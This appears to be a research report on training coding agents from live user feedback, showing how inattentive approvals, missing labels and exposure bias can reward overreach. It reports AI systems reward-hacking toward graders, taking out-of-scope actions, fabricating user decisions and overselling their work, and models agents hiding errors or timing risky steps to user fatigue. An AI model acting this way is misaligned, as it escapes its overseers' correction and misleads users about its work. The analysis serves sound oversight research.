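The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, while their preferences between the other parties changed little. The increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed on the set closest to everyday use, which consisted of ordinary programming exercises for agents.

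These models learned from automated graders, and nobody has published the same test on an agent trained on live users. When the reward comes from users' reactions, following the grader and pleasing the user will often lead to the same action. They lead to different actions when what is logged differs from what the user wants. For example, a reward-seeking agent that knew what Cursor measures would be careful with edits that users might undo, but would have no such reason to avoid a push that isn't logged.

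Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the model from which Cursor built Composer 2, it rose from 2 to 15. If live training works in a similar way, an agent could learn more than one bad habit from a loophole that stays open, which is a good reason to close it quickly.

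### The missing before-and-after test

The search for this report found no trial that measured an agent's out-of-scope actions before and after training on live user signals. In the closest study, *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team compared overaction scores after span-level KTO and after plain fine-tuning on the same users' conversations. The comparison shows which method worked better, but not whether either agent overstepped more or less than the original model.

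Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions an "eager editing" evaluation, which checks how the model responds to questions that call for no code changes. Other evaluations cover ambiguous requests and interruptions. The report gives no scores for any of them, and Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they are among the tests that each new checkpoint must pass.

Research on measuring overreach is also new. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026), a survey, lists only one paper in its category for scope creep, *Overeager Coding Agents*. That benchmark of 500 scenarios shows that overreach can be measured, but that the rate depends heavily on the program surrounding the model. Out-of-scope actions occurred in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with three permissive coding tools, and in 0.2% to 4.5% with OpenHands, which stops to ask. The rate for a single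 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the tool. A before-and-after test would therefore have to keep the tool and its permission settings fixed.

Lim and Neo's method would suit such a test. They cut 100 real coding sessions from SWE-chat at a natural stopping point, then have each agent under test continue from there while a language model plays the user and supplies the tool results. In one scenario the user asks only "how" and "why" questions, so the agent oversteps if it changes the project at all. Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. Its developer, Moonshot, suspects that training on long tasks made it too proactive, but Lim and Neo can't confirm this because they compared finished models from different companies.

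A developer could run the same sessions with a checkpoint from before live training, one from after it, and a third trained for just as long without user signals. Rare actions, such as misusing a colleague's credential, would need many more sessions. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% with 80% probability would take about 1,100 per version. Cursor, which produces a new checkpoint every few hours, could start with less effort by publishing its eager-editing scores for successive versions. Those scores would show whether live training makes Composer more likely to edit when a user has only asked a question, but not whether it makes Composer more likely to use a token it finds.

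## Approval of changes nobody read

Cursor relies on users to object when live training goes wrong, but they can only object to what they notice. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

Careful users could also produce a 97% approval rate. If 1 command in 100 is unacceptable, a user who reads every prompt and judges each one correctly will approve 99%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It adds that users seem to examine plans more closely. This difference is some evidence of reflexive approval, but users may also reject a plan just to add a detail, while a prompt to run the tests leaves little to discuss.

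Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. That type could be something as mild as reading files, but the finding still fits the date-test user well. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

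*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It also points out that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. If the user objected to the purpose of a command, the agent may try a different command for the same purpose, and a tired user may approve it. The log would then contain an approval for something the user had already refused.

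### A dangerous command among routine ones

To test users' attention, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, while the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

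The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, fatigue does not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and a low score for human reviewers helped its case.

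Real overstepping may be harder to recognise than a planted command. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports testing an earlier classifier on 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history. A person reading an approval prompt has to make the same judgement, usually in a few seconds.

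People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a scripted day of 18 actions. The published figures imply that participants who judged every action separately blocked about 60% of the overreach. They had far fewer prompts to answer than many programmers do, and the actions concerned everyday matters such as money and email. A second group first set standing rules, mostly choosing "ask", and blocked about 20 percentage points less. Participants in that group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. Some may have read the request and liked the idea, so inattention may not explain every approval.

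Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. By the model's grades, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

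This comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps based on the kind of work they were doing, and Anthropic gives no session counts. The 6.3% is still useful to anyone building approval labels, because it shows that serious, unrequested harm occurs in sessions with a human approver. Some of the harmful actions may have run under a standing rule, but any that the user approved at a prompt would receive a positive label.

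### How much an approval tells the developer

A simple model shows how inattention affects the labels. Suppose users read a share q of their prompts and approve the rest unread, and that everyone who reads a prompt refuses every unacceptable action. Then:

P(approved | unacceptable) = 1 − q

In Anthropic's experiment this probability was 86.4%, which gives q = 13.6% if readers recognise every unacceptable action they read about. Real readers miss some, and if they recognise only a share s, the probability becomes 1 − qs and the experiment gives only the product, qs = 0.136. That could mean that 13.6% of the testers read the prompt and all of them saw the danger, or that 40% read it and about a third of those saw the danger.

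*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests that readers miss a lot because prompts show a command and not its effects. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. The study found such uninformative prompts in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. In the date-test case, the prompt for the push might not have shown where the access token came from, so even a careful reader could have approved it.

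Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an action is unacceptable once the user has answered. Suppose 1% of proposed actions are unacceptable and users refuse 13.6% of them. Suppose they also refuse 2% of acceptable actions, for example because they would rather run the command themselves. The 1% and the 2% are assumptions. In 100,000 prompts:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable actions | 864 | 136 | 1,000 |
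| Acceptable actions | 97,020 | 1,980 | 99,000 |
| Chance that the action is unacceptable | 0.88% | 6.4% | 1% |

An approval lowers the chance that an action is bad only from 1% to 0.88%, so the developer learns almost nothing from it. A refusal raises the chance to 6.4%, a much bigger change, although most refused actions are still acceptable. If users refused only 0.5% of acceptable actions, the chance after a refusal would rise to about 22%, but the chance after an approval would barely change, at about 0.87%. Approvals become informative only when users catch more of the bad actions. If they caught 89%, as the classifier did, an approval would lower the chance to 0.11%.

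Now suppose a developer uses the answers directly as a reward, with +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. An action that no reader would accept still earns, on average:

0.864 − 0.136 = +0.73

In the simple model, an unacceptable action earns an average reward of 1 − 2q, which is positive whenever users read fewer than half their prompts. With q set to the 5% refusal rate from late in a session, the average is +0.90. If the agent can tell how long a session has lasted, training could teach it to delay risky steps until the user has stopped paying attention.

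An acceptable action earns +0.96 under the same assumptions, so the agent still earns more by replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one. The problem is worse with optional steps, where the alternative is doing nothing, which earns 0. The date-test agent could have stopped after the repair, but the three commands for the push would have added about 2.2 to its expected reward. Removing this incentive would take a penalty of about 6.4 points per refusal, or 19 if users catch only 5% of unacceptable actions.

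More data can help a reward model rank actions correctly. If thousands of users answer prompts for the same kind of action, the model can learn that people approve 86% of unacceptable actions and 98% of acceptable ones. But this works only if users refuse for the same reasons across all kinds of action. If they refuse 15% of database commands because they prefer to run those themselves, the model will rank an acceptable database command below an unacceptable push that 86% of users approved without reading.

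### Accepted code and security faults

Code that users keep has the same weakness as a prompt they approve, because they may not have read either one. Baumann and colleagues divide SWE-chat sessions by who wrote the committed code. They call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of that code, and "collaborative" if the user and the agent both contributed.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
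|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent's lines that reached a commit | Not applicable | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Vibe-coded work introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per line as collaborative work, yet it would look better if a developer used acceptance as the label. The researchers counted vulnerabilities by running Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on each project before and after a commit and comparing the results.

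Baumann and colleagues suggest two explanations for the higher acceptance. The agent's code may have been closer to what the user wanted, perhaps because people leave agents alone with tasks that agents do well, or users may have examined the code less closely. Part of the difference may also come from how the groups are defined. If a user reads the agent's code and rewrites 2% of the committed lines, the session counts as collaborative rather than vibe coding, so vibe-coding sessions will tend to show fewer corrections regardless of the code's quality.

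The vulnerabilities make the second explanation more likely. If agents simply wrote less secure code than people, the vulnerability rate would rise with the agent's share of the work. The published session averages imply that agents wrote roughly 42% of the committed code in collaborative sessions. At that share, collaborative commits would contain about 0.27 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines if agent code always had the vibe-coding rate and human code the human-only rate. They contain only 0.15, possibly because people read the agent's code.

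This estimate is rough because it applies an average over sessions to a rate per line. Vibe-coded projects may also be of a different kind from the others. Two Semgrep rules account for 46% of the findings, and one of them concerns how automated builds on GitHub are configured. If people often vibe code new projects that need this configuration, the gap could be large even if they read the code as carefully as anyone else.

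Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts in every mode, so vibe coders do pay attention to something. Presumably they try the program and complain when something goes wrong. But a program with a security hole usually works normally for its owner, so trying it will not reveal the hole. Code survival therefore measures how well the agent satisfies the checks users make. Those checks may be changing, as vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

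### Reports that oversell the work

A user who does not read the code has to rely heavily on the agent's description of it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, examined how often these descriptions are misleading. It counted a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supported. Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts, and a second model challenged every case that Opus marked as severe.

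The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, including 1.8% with severe cases. Much of it was mild. In one borderline example, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not log in to see the page. The judge also counted misleading claims that the agent later corrected. The rate was only 5.7% in Transluce's own coding sessions, so overselling varies a lot with the users, tasks or models. A developer can't assume either figure applies to another product.

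In one severe case, an agent corrupted the approval record. The user had started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask about each decision. The question tool was broken, and 16 times it returned a message that the user had answered, without including an answer. Each time, the agent made up a choice and attributed it to the user. It then committed a file of these choices for other agents to follow. The user was baffled because they had never seen a question. A developer who counted answered questions in the log would have wrongly credited the user with 16 decisions.

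That user noticed and complained, but most people who receive a bad answer from a chatbot do not. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it classified 62,557 as having failed in some way. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Often the user left, or the chatbot confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it.

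Of the conversations without visible complaint, 37,443 went well and 49,368 failed invisibly. A developer who treated silence as approval would have labeled them all positive, even though 57% were failures.

Coding agents probably do better than this. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and most had only one user message, so the user had no chance to complain in them. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Visible failures were also most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something is broken.

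Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate makes silence a better label, because silence now follows a good answer much more often. The finding that most remaining failures were invisible is weaker evidence, because no real user saw the new answers or had a chance to object to them.

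### Learning from people who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out the theory of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), before most of these measurements existed. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. Earlier theory had assumed that these people see everything that happened.

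Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and let O(s) be the part that the person sees. The person does not know s, so they judge it by averaging over the events that they think could have produced what they saw:

G_obs(s) = E[G(s′) | O(s)]

Here s′ is any of those possible sequences, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. Training then maximises the average of G_obs instead of the average of G, so the agent learns to do what looks best to the person.

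Lang and colleagues identify two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the agent gets a better score by causing people to overestimate its work more. The definition does not require intent to deceive. In overjustification, the agent makes people underestimate its work less, but does worse work as a result. They consider the case where the same events always look the same to the person. They prove that an agent that is then optimal for G_obs but not for G must do at least one of these, compared with an agent that is optimal for G but not for G_obs.

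In the main example, an agent installs graphics software while a person reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose they value a failed installation at −5 and a skipped one at 0, and think there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure. They then value the empty log at −0.5 and a visible error at −5, so training encourages the agent to hide its errors. If the person is too suspicious of empty logs, training can instead encourage the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

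More feedback does not necessarily solve the problem, even if the developer knows exactly what people saw and believed. Lang and colleagues show that feedback can leave some differences in value undetermined because those differences cancel out in the person's expectations. In the date-test case, a push with the user's own credential and a push with the token the agent found could produce identical prompts. If users never see the difference, the developer can't learn from any number of answers that they would mind one push and not the other.

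The theorem describes an ideal agent trained on unlimited comparisons, so it does not predict how far a real agent would go. But the coding tools come close to the situation it assumes. The agent sees every file and command, while the user sees some prompts, perhaps a diff, and a report the agent wrote about its own work.

### When not reading is reasonable

Users can have good reasons not to read. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to read an approval prompt properly and 1 action in 100 is unacceptable. Even a reader who never misses anything will spend about 17 minutes reading for each unacceptable action they catch. That is worthwhile if the action would take a day to repair, but not if the user could undo it in a minute. Anthropic applies similar reasoning in auto mode, which lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check by the classifier because the user can review those edits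 later through version control.

An agent can also earn its user's trust. Someone who has watched it run tests 500 times without trouble has good reason to approve the next run without reading the request. Wu and colleagues cite usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupt more often. The experienced users seem to have shifted their attention from individual prompts to the general direction of the work. This trust is usually conditional, though. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

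Lang and colleagues also describe a case in which a person could give correct feedback without seeing anything. The person would need to know exactly how the agent tends to behave and reason perfectly about the consequences, and could then work out how well such an agent does on average. The researchers call this case unrealistic, but a weaker version of it applies to anyone who has used the same agent for months.

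These arguments are better reasons for users to approve changes unread than for developers to use those approvals as labels. A user who approves out of trust is judging the agent's record, so the approval is some evidence about the agent's usual actions but very little about an unusual one, such as pushing code with a token it found. Developers most need users to judge unusual actions of this kind.

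The track record users rely on may also come from an older version of the agent. Cursor can replace its model several times a day, but users won't reassess how much to trust it each time. If training makes the agent slightly more likely to overstep, users will at first keep approving its actions because the previous version behaved well. A developer who trains on those approvals will then reinforce the overstepping.

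## Which users, sessions and actions produce labels

A user who approves a prompt without reading it produces a poor label. Many other actions get no label at all, because the user had turned prompts off, gave up on the session or never saw the agent try that kind of step. If the labelled actions differ systematically from the unlabelled ones, the resulting selection effect can mislead a developer even when every recorded label is correct.

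### Missing at random and missing not at random

*PUID* (2026), a paper on recommender systems (programs that choose which films or products to show people), distinguishes two ways ratings can be missing. Ratings are missing at random if the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what it would have been. They are missing not at random if it does, for example because people mostly rate things they enjoy.

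Suppose an agent upgrades a library without being asked in 1,000 sessions. If all the users gave their opinion, 600 would welcome the upgrade and 400 would object. The table shows what a developer would record under two patterns of response:

| Who responds | Approvals | Objections | Apparent approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all users | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 5% of pleased users and 50% of displeased users | 30 | 200 | 13% |

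When responses are missing at random, responses from a fifth of the users give the right approval rate. When they aren't missing at random, the developer has slightly more responses, but the approval rate calculated from them is far too low. Counting silence as approval gives 80%, which is too high. A developer who has only the log can't tell how far off either figure is.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write this problem as an equation for chatbot users who copy answers they like:

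Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on that opinion. The log records a copy (Y = 1) only when both are 1. If there is no copy, the user may have disliked the answer, or liked it but had no reason to copy it. T also depends on the kind of answer. People often copy factual answers into their notes, but they rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it.

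Agent logs contain clear objections, such as refusals and reverts, which data on copying lack. But how likely users are to object still depends on the kind of action. Users can undo an edit they see in a diff, but few will object when the agent reads a file without telling them. A reward model trained on these objections could learn that reading private files is safer than editing code.

### New and experienced users

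People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience, so the labels they leave also change. In early 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

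Anthropic attributes both increases to experienced users watching the work as a whole instead of approving each action. When a new user doesn't interrupt a turn, they may therefore have approved every action in it, while an experienced user may have watched and seen no problem, or may not have been watching.

Anthropic also mentions other possible causes. Claude Code's settings at the time made new users approve actions by default, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. People who reached that number were unusually heavy users, and anyone who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before. Some of the difference between them and newer users may therefore have existed from the start.

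A change in the mix of users can look like a change in the agent. Suppose new users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users interrupt 9%. If experienced users' share of all turns grows from 20% to 60%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5.8% to 7.4%, even though the agent is no worse.

People who have used an agent for a long time may not know the subject they are using it for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covered about 400,000 sessions, used Claude to rate how well users seemed to understand the task at hand, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. On this scale, a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert on what an accounting script must do.

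When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Verified success required firm evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Experts are evidently better at getting an agent back on course, which probably includes noticing its mistakes. But the study doesn't cleanly measure how much more they notice, because Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse, so some users counted as experts partly because they objected.

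Experts also give less feedback per action. An expert's prompt typically led to about 12 actions and a novice's to about five. If users reply once per prompt, novices give 12 replies over 60 actions and experts give five. A developer who weights every reply equally will therefore learn mostly from novices, who are the least able to judge the work.

Agents influence experts too. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. They would be unlikely to agree with the agent that often if they had decided independently. They weren't necessarily wrong to follow it, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. But their acceptances partly reflect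 the agent's preference, so training on them will strengthen that preference.

### Actions that run without a prompt

Users can remove the prompts for particular actions. In Claude Code, they do this with allow-rules, which let matching commands run without asking. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed a language interpreter, such as Python or Node, which can run almost any code the agent writes. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns permission prompts off.

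The same date-test session would produce very different records under these settings:

| Setting | Prompts the user answers |
|---|---|
| Manual mode | 14 |
| Manual mode with a rule that allows Python | 7, if the tests and the upgrade both run through Python |
| Bypass mode | 0 |
| Auto mode | Normally 0 |

A user might write the Python rule just to stop being asked about tests. The rule would also remove both prompts for the upgrade, so the developer would lose the user's two decisions about a step the user never requested.

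Allow-rules also change the approval rate. Suppose a log contains 1,000 prompts, 800 for routine commands and 200 for unusual ones. If users approve 99.5% of the routine commands and 87% of the unusual ones, the overall rate is 97%, as in Claude Code. Suppose users then write rules that remove three quarters of the routine prompts. They approve 199 of the remaining 200 routine commands and the same 174 unusual ones, so the rate falls to 93%. A developer could conclude from this that the agent had become more reckless, even though neither the agent nor anyone's opinion had changed.

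The real figure of 97% also covers only the prompts that people saw. Users who would have approved everything may already have turned prompts off. If so, those who still answer are more careful than the average user, and their answers understate how readily users let the agent act.

An allow-rule is reasonable evidence that the user approves of the tests they had in mind, but much weaker evidence that they approve of a script the agent wrote months later.

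On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans, including Pro, Max and Team. People who had already set a different default kept it, and Enterprise and API customers initially had to opt in. Since then, manual decisions have come mainly from people who chose to keep manual mode and from businesses, whose data AI developers often leave out of training. Comparing approval rates before and after that date would therefore mean comparing different groups of people.

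In auto mode, manual prompts return only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Claude may also ask the user directly after a single block. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, so the other 90% would have no user decisions about blocked actions. These decisions are probably more informative than approvals of routine tests, because they concern actions the classifier flagged as suspicious. But they exclude actions the classifier wrongly allowed, such as the 11% of dangerous commands it missed in the tester experiment.

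Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on its public API for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Agents have more to decide for themselves in complex tasks, so labels are likely to be scarcest where developers most need evidence about how an agent acts on its own initiative.

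### Sessions that end without a verdict

Users who give up on an agent often produce no label. SWE-chat, for instance, includes only sessions in which the user made at least one commit.

Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. The captured sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If users abandoned a further share a of all sessions, and each of those deserves a score of 0, the true average is (1 − a) × 73.2:

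| Share of all sessions abandoned | Average success score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows the real share. A score of 0 may also be too low, because people can learn something from code they discard. Some of the missing sessions may have gone well, since a user who only wanted an explanation might leave satisfied without committing anything.

The failures in the dataset give some idea of the ones it leaves out. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest scores and often found that the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful. These users must have committed something anyway, or their sessions would not be in the dataset.

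Anthropic's study of expertise could measure abandonment more directly because it used transcripts, which exist whether or not the user commits code. It counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and nobody had written any code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Because abandoned sessions contain no code to keep or revert, a dataset built from commits would miss these failures and make the agent appear to suit novices better than it does. It would miss about 190 failures per 1,000 troubled novice sessions, but only 50 to 70 per 1,000 troubled expert sessions.

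Satisfied users can also leave without saying so. In the same study, managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupation, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers' skills may transfer to directing an agent, and that managers may also be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. A reward that depends on praise would favour agent behaviour that suits the users who habitually give praise.

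A dataset's results can also change as it grows. Between April and September 2026, SWE-chat expanded from 205 to 707 repositories, Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that reached a commit rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The agents may have improved, or the newer contributors may have had easier projects or lower standards, but the totals alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The figures for committed code also come from only 47.7% of sessions, because the researchers could not match committed lines to the other sessions with certainty.

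### Steps the agent stops taking

Training affects which actions users get to judge. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) distinguishes selection bias, which arises because users choose what to rate, from exposure bias, which arises because they can respond only to what the system shows them. A customer may have wanted a product they never saw. Similarly, if an agent never adds a regression test (a test that detects the return of an old bug), its developer gets no evidence about whether users would like one.

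An early mistake can therefore become permanent. Suppose 90% of users would keep an unrequested regression test, and the reward makes the agent add one only if it estimates that more than 75% would keep it. The agent tries this in 10 sessions. There is about a 7% chance that three or more of those users delete the test. If they do, the estimated keep rate is 70% or lower, so the agent stops adding tests and gets no further labels that could correct the estimate.

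The opposite mistake, overestimating how many users would keep a step, tends to correct itself. If only 60% of users would keep a step, there is about a 17% chance that at least eight of the first 10 do. The agent then keeps taking the step, more users delete the result, and the estimate falls. But this happens only if users notice the step, and in the date-test case they didn't notice the push.

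Bad luck on this scale is unlikely for common actions in a product with thousands of users. An agent is more likely to stop taking an action because an early version did it badly. Suppose the early version wrote unreliable tests and users rightly deleted them. A later version might be able to write good tests, but training has already taught it not to try. Training rarely reduces the probability of an action to exactly zero, so the agent may still add a test occasionally, but if it does so once in 10,000 sessions, new evidence will arrive very slowly. Training only on recent data, as Cursor does, avoids outdated labels but can't supply labels for actions the current model no longer takes.

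The alternatives an agent offers alongside an action also affect whether users choose it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) discusses earlier work showing that bias can arise when a system tends to show some items next to popular alternatives and others next to unpopular ones. An agent that asks the user to choose between two approaches could create the same bias. If it usually presents a library upgrade next to an obviously worse option, users will often choose the upgrade, and the developer may overestimate how much they want upgrades in general.

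Users can also disappear from the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommender system in which users stay only if the system makes a positive decision about them. In the long run, one of two groups made up 8.9% of users, although it had not been underrepresented at the start. In both groups, the more interested users stayed.

A coding agent could lose users in a similar way. Suppose 500 users like initiative and object to 10% of the agent's unrequested steps, while another 500 dislike it and object to 50%. The overall objection rate is 30%. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second leave each month, the rate falls to about 21% after six months, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. If the developer responded to the lower rate by making the agent take more initiative, more of the users who object would leave.

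### What more data does not cure

More data reduces random error but not bias. In the library example, 230 responses gave an approval rate of 13%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 100 times as many responses, the margin would shrink to about 0.4 points, but the estimate would still be 47 points below the true rate.

More sessions help with rare actions, and with unlucky results in the first few trials if the agent keeps taking the step. They also help compare new and experienced users, provided that the log records experience and both groups still give some answers. But they don't remove the differences between users who respond and users who don't. They also don't recover sessions that the logging tool never saves, the opinions of people who have left, or decisions about commands that always run without a prompt.

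*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* defines a model as resistant to exposure bias if, given unlimited data, its ranking of the options does not depend on how often it showed each one. The agent that gave up on regression tests would fail this standard, because even after a million more sessions its low rating of them would still be based on the first 10. A model that meets the standard can still rank the options wrongly because of other biases.

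Reweighting can correct for a group that is underrepresented in the data by counting its labels more heavily, but only if the group has produced some labels.

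## Correcting the labels

Developers can correct some of these errors, but each correction needs a number that the log doesn't contain, such as how often users read what they approve or how long they take to notice a fault. They have to measure or assume that number, and a wrong assumption can make the labels worse.

### Giving attentive approvals more weight

An approval is better evidence if the user examined the action first. A developer could record whether the user opened the diff, scrolled through it or ran the program, and give more weight in training to approvals that followed any of these checks.

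The right weight depends on how many unacceptable actions such users catch. If they refuse a share s of unacceptable actions and a share f of acceptable ones, each approval from them multiplies the odds that the action is unacceptable by (1 − s)/(1 − f). With the 13.6% from Anthropic's planted commands as s and 2% as f, this factor is 0.88. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who judged every action separately refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the required ones, so each of their approvals multiplies the odds by 0.43.

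This method works only if opening, scrolling and testing are signs of a useful check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with basic Python skills an agent that wrote small functions. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke one stated requirement. For example, its billing code ignored refunds. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality.

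| What the participant did | Attempts | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, including only the compulsory checks | 71 | 28 (39%) |
| At least one extra check | 65 | 28 (43%) |
| A check aimed at a risk in the requirements | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| A check that exposed the defect | 35 | 26 (74%) |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so a label that rewards any check would barely separate careful users from careless ones. The content of the check matters much more. A user who enters a charge and an equal refund will expose the billing fault, but one who reruns the supplied example will not. A log shows that both ran the program, but a developer would need a person or a model to judge what each run could have revealed.

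Time was a more promising measure. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed it (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading. However, some of the extra minutes probably went into repairing the defect, so a long session may partly result from noticing it. Asking participants how confident they were didn't help, because they answered 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the attempts that left the defect in place.

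Eye movements were no better. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a study of code review, treats the length of the eye's jumps between points as a sign of how thoroughly someone reads. Dissanayake and colleagues found shorter jumps in successful attempts overall, but the difference was not reliable when they compared each person's successes with their own failures.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 programming students a code-completion tool that made some deliberately wrong one-line suggestions, such as counting down when the program needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones (correlation 0.73), partly because someone who accepts everything also accepts every error. How long students took to respond to a suggestion was only weakly related to how many errors they accepted (−0.26).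 Students who ran their code more often tended to accept more wrong suggestions, possibly because they relied on the tests to find mistakes, so a test run can mean that the user read less.

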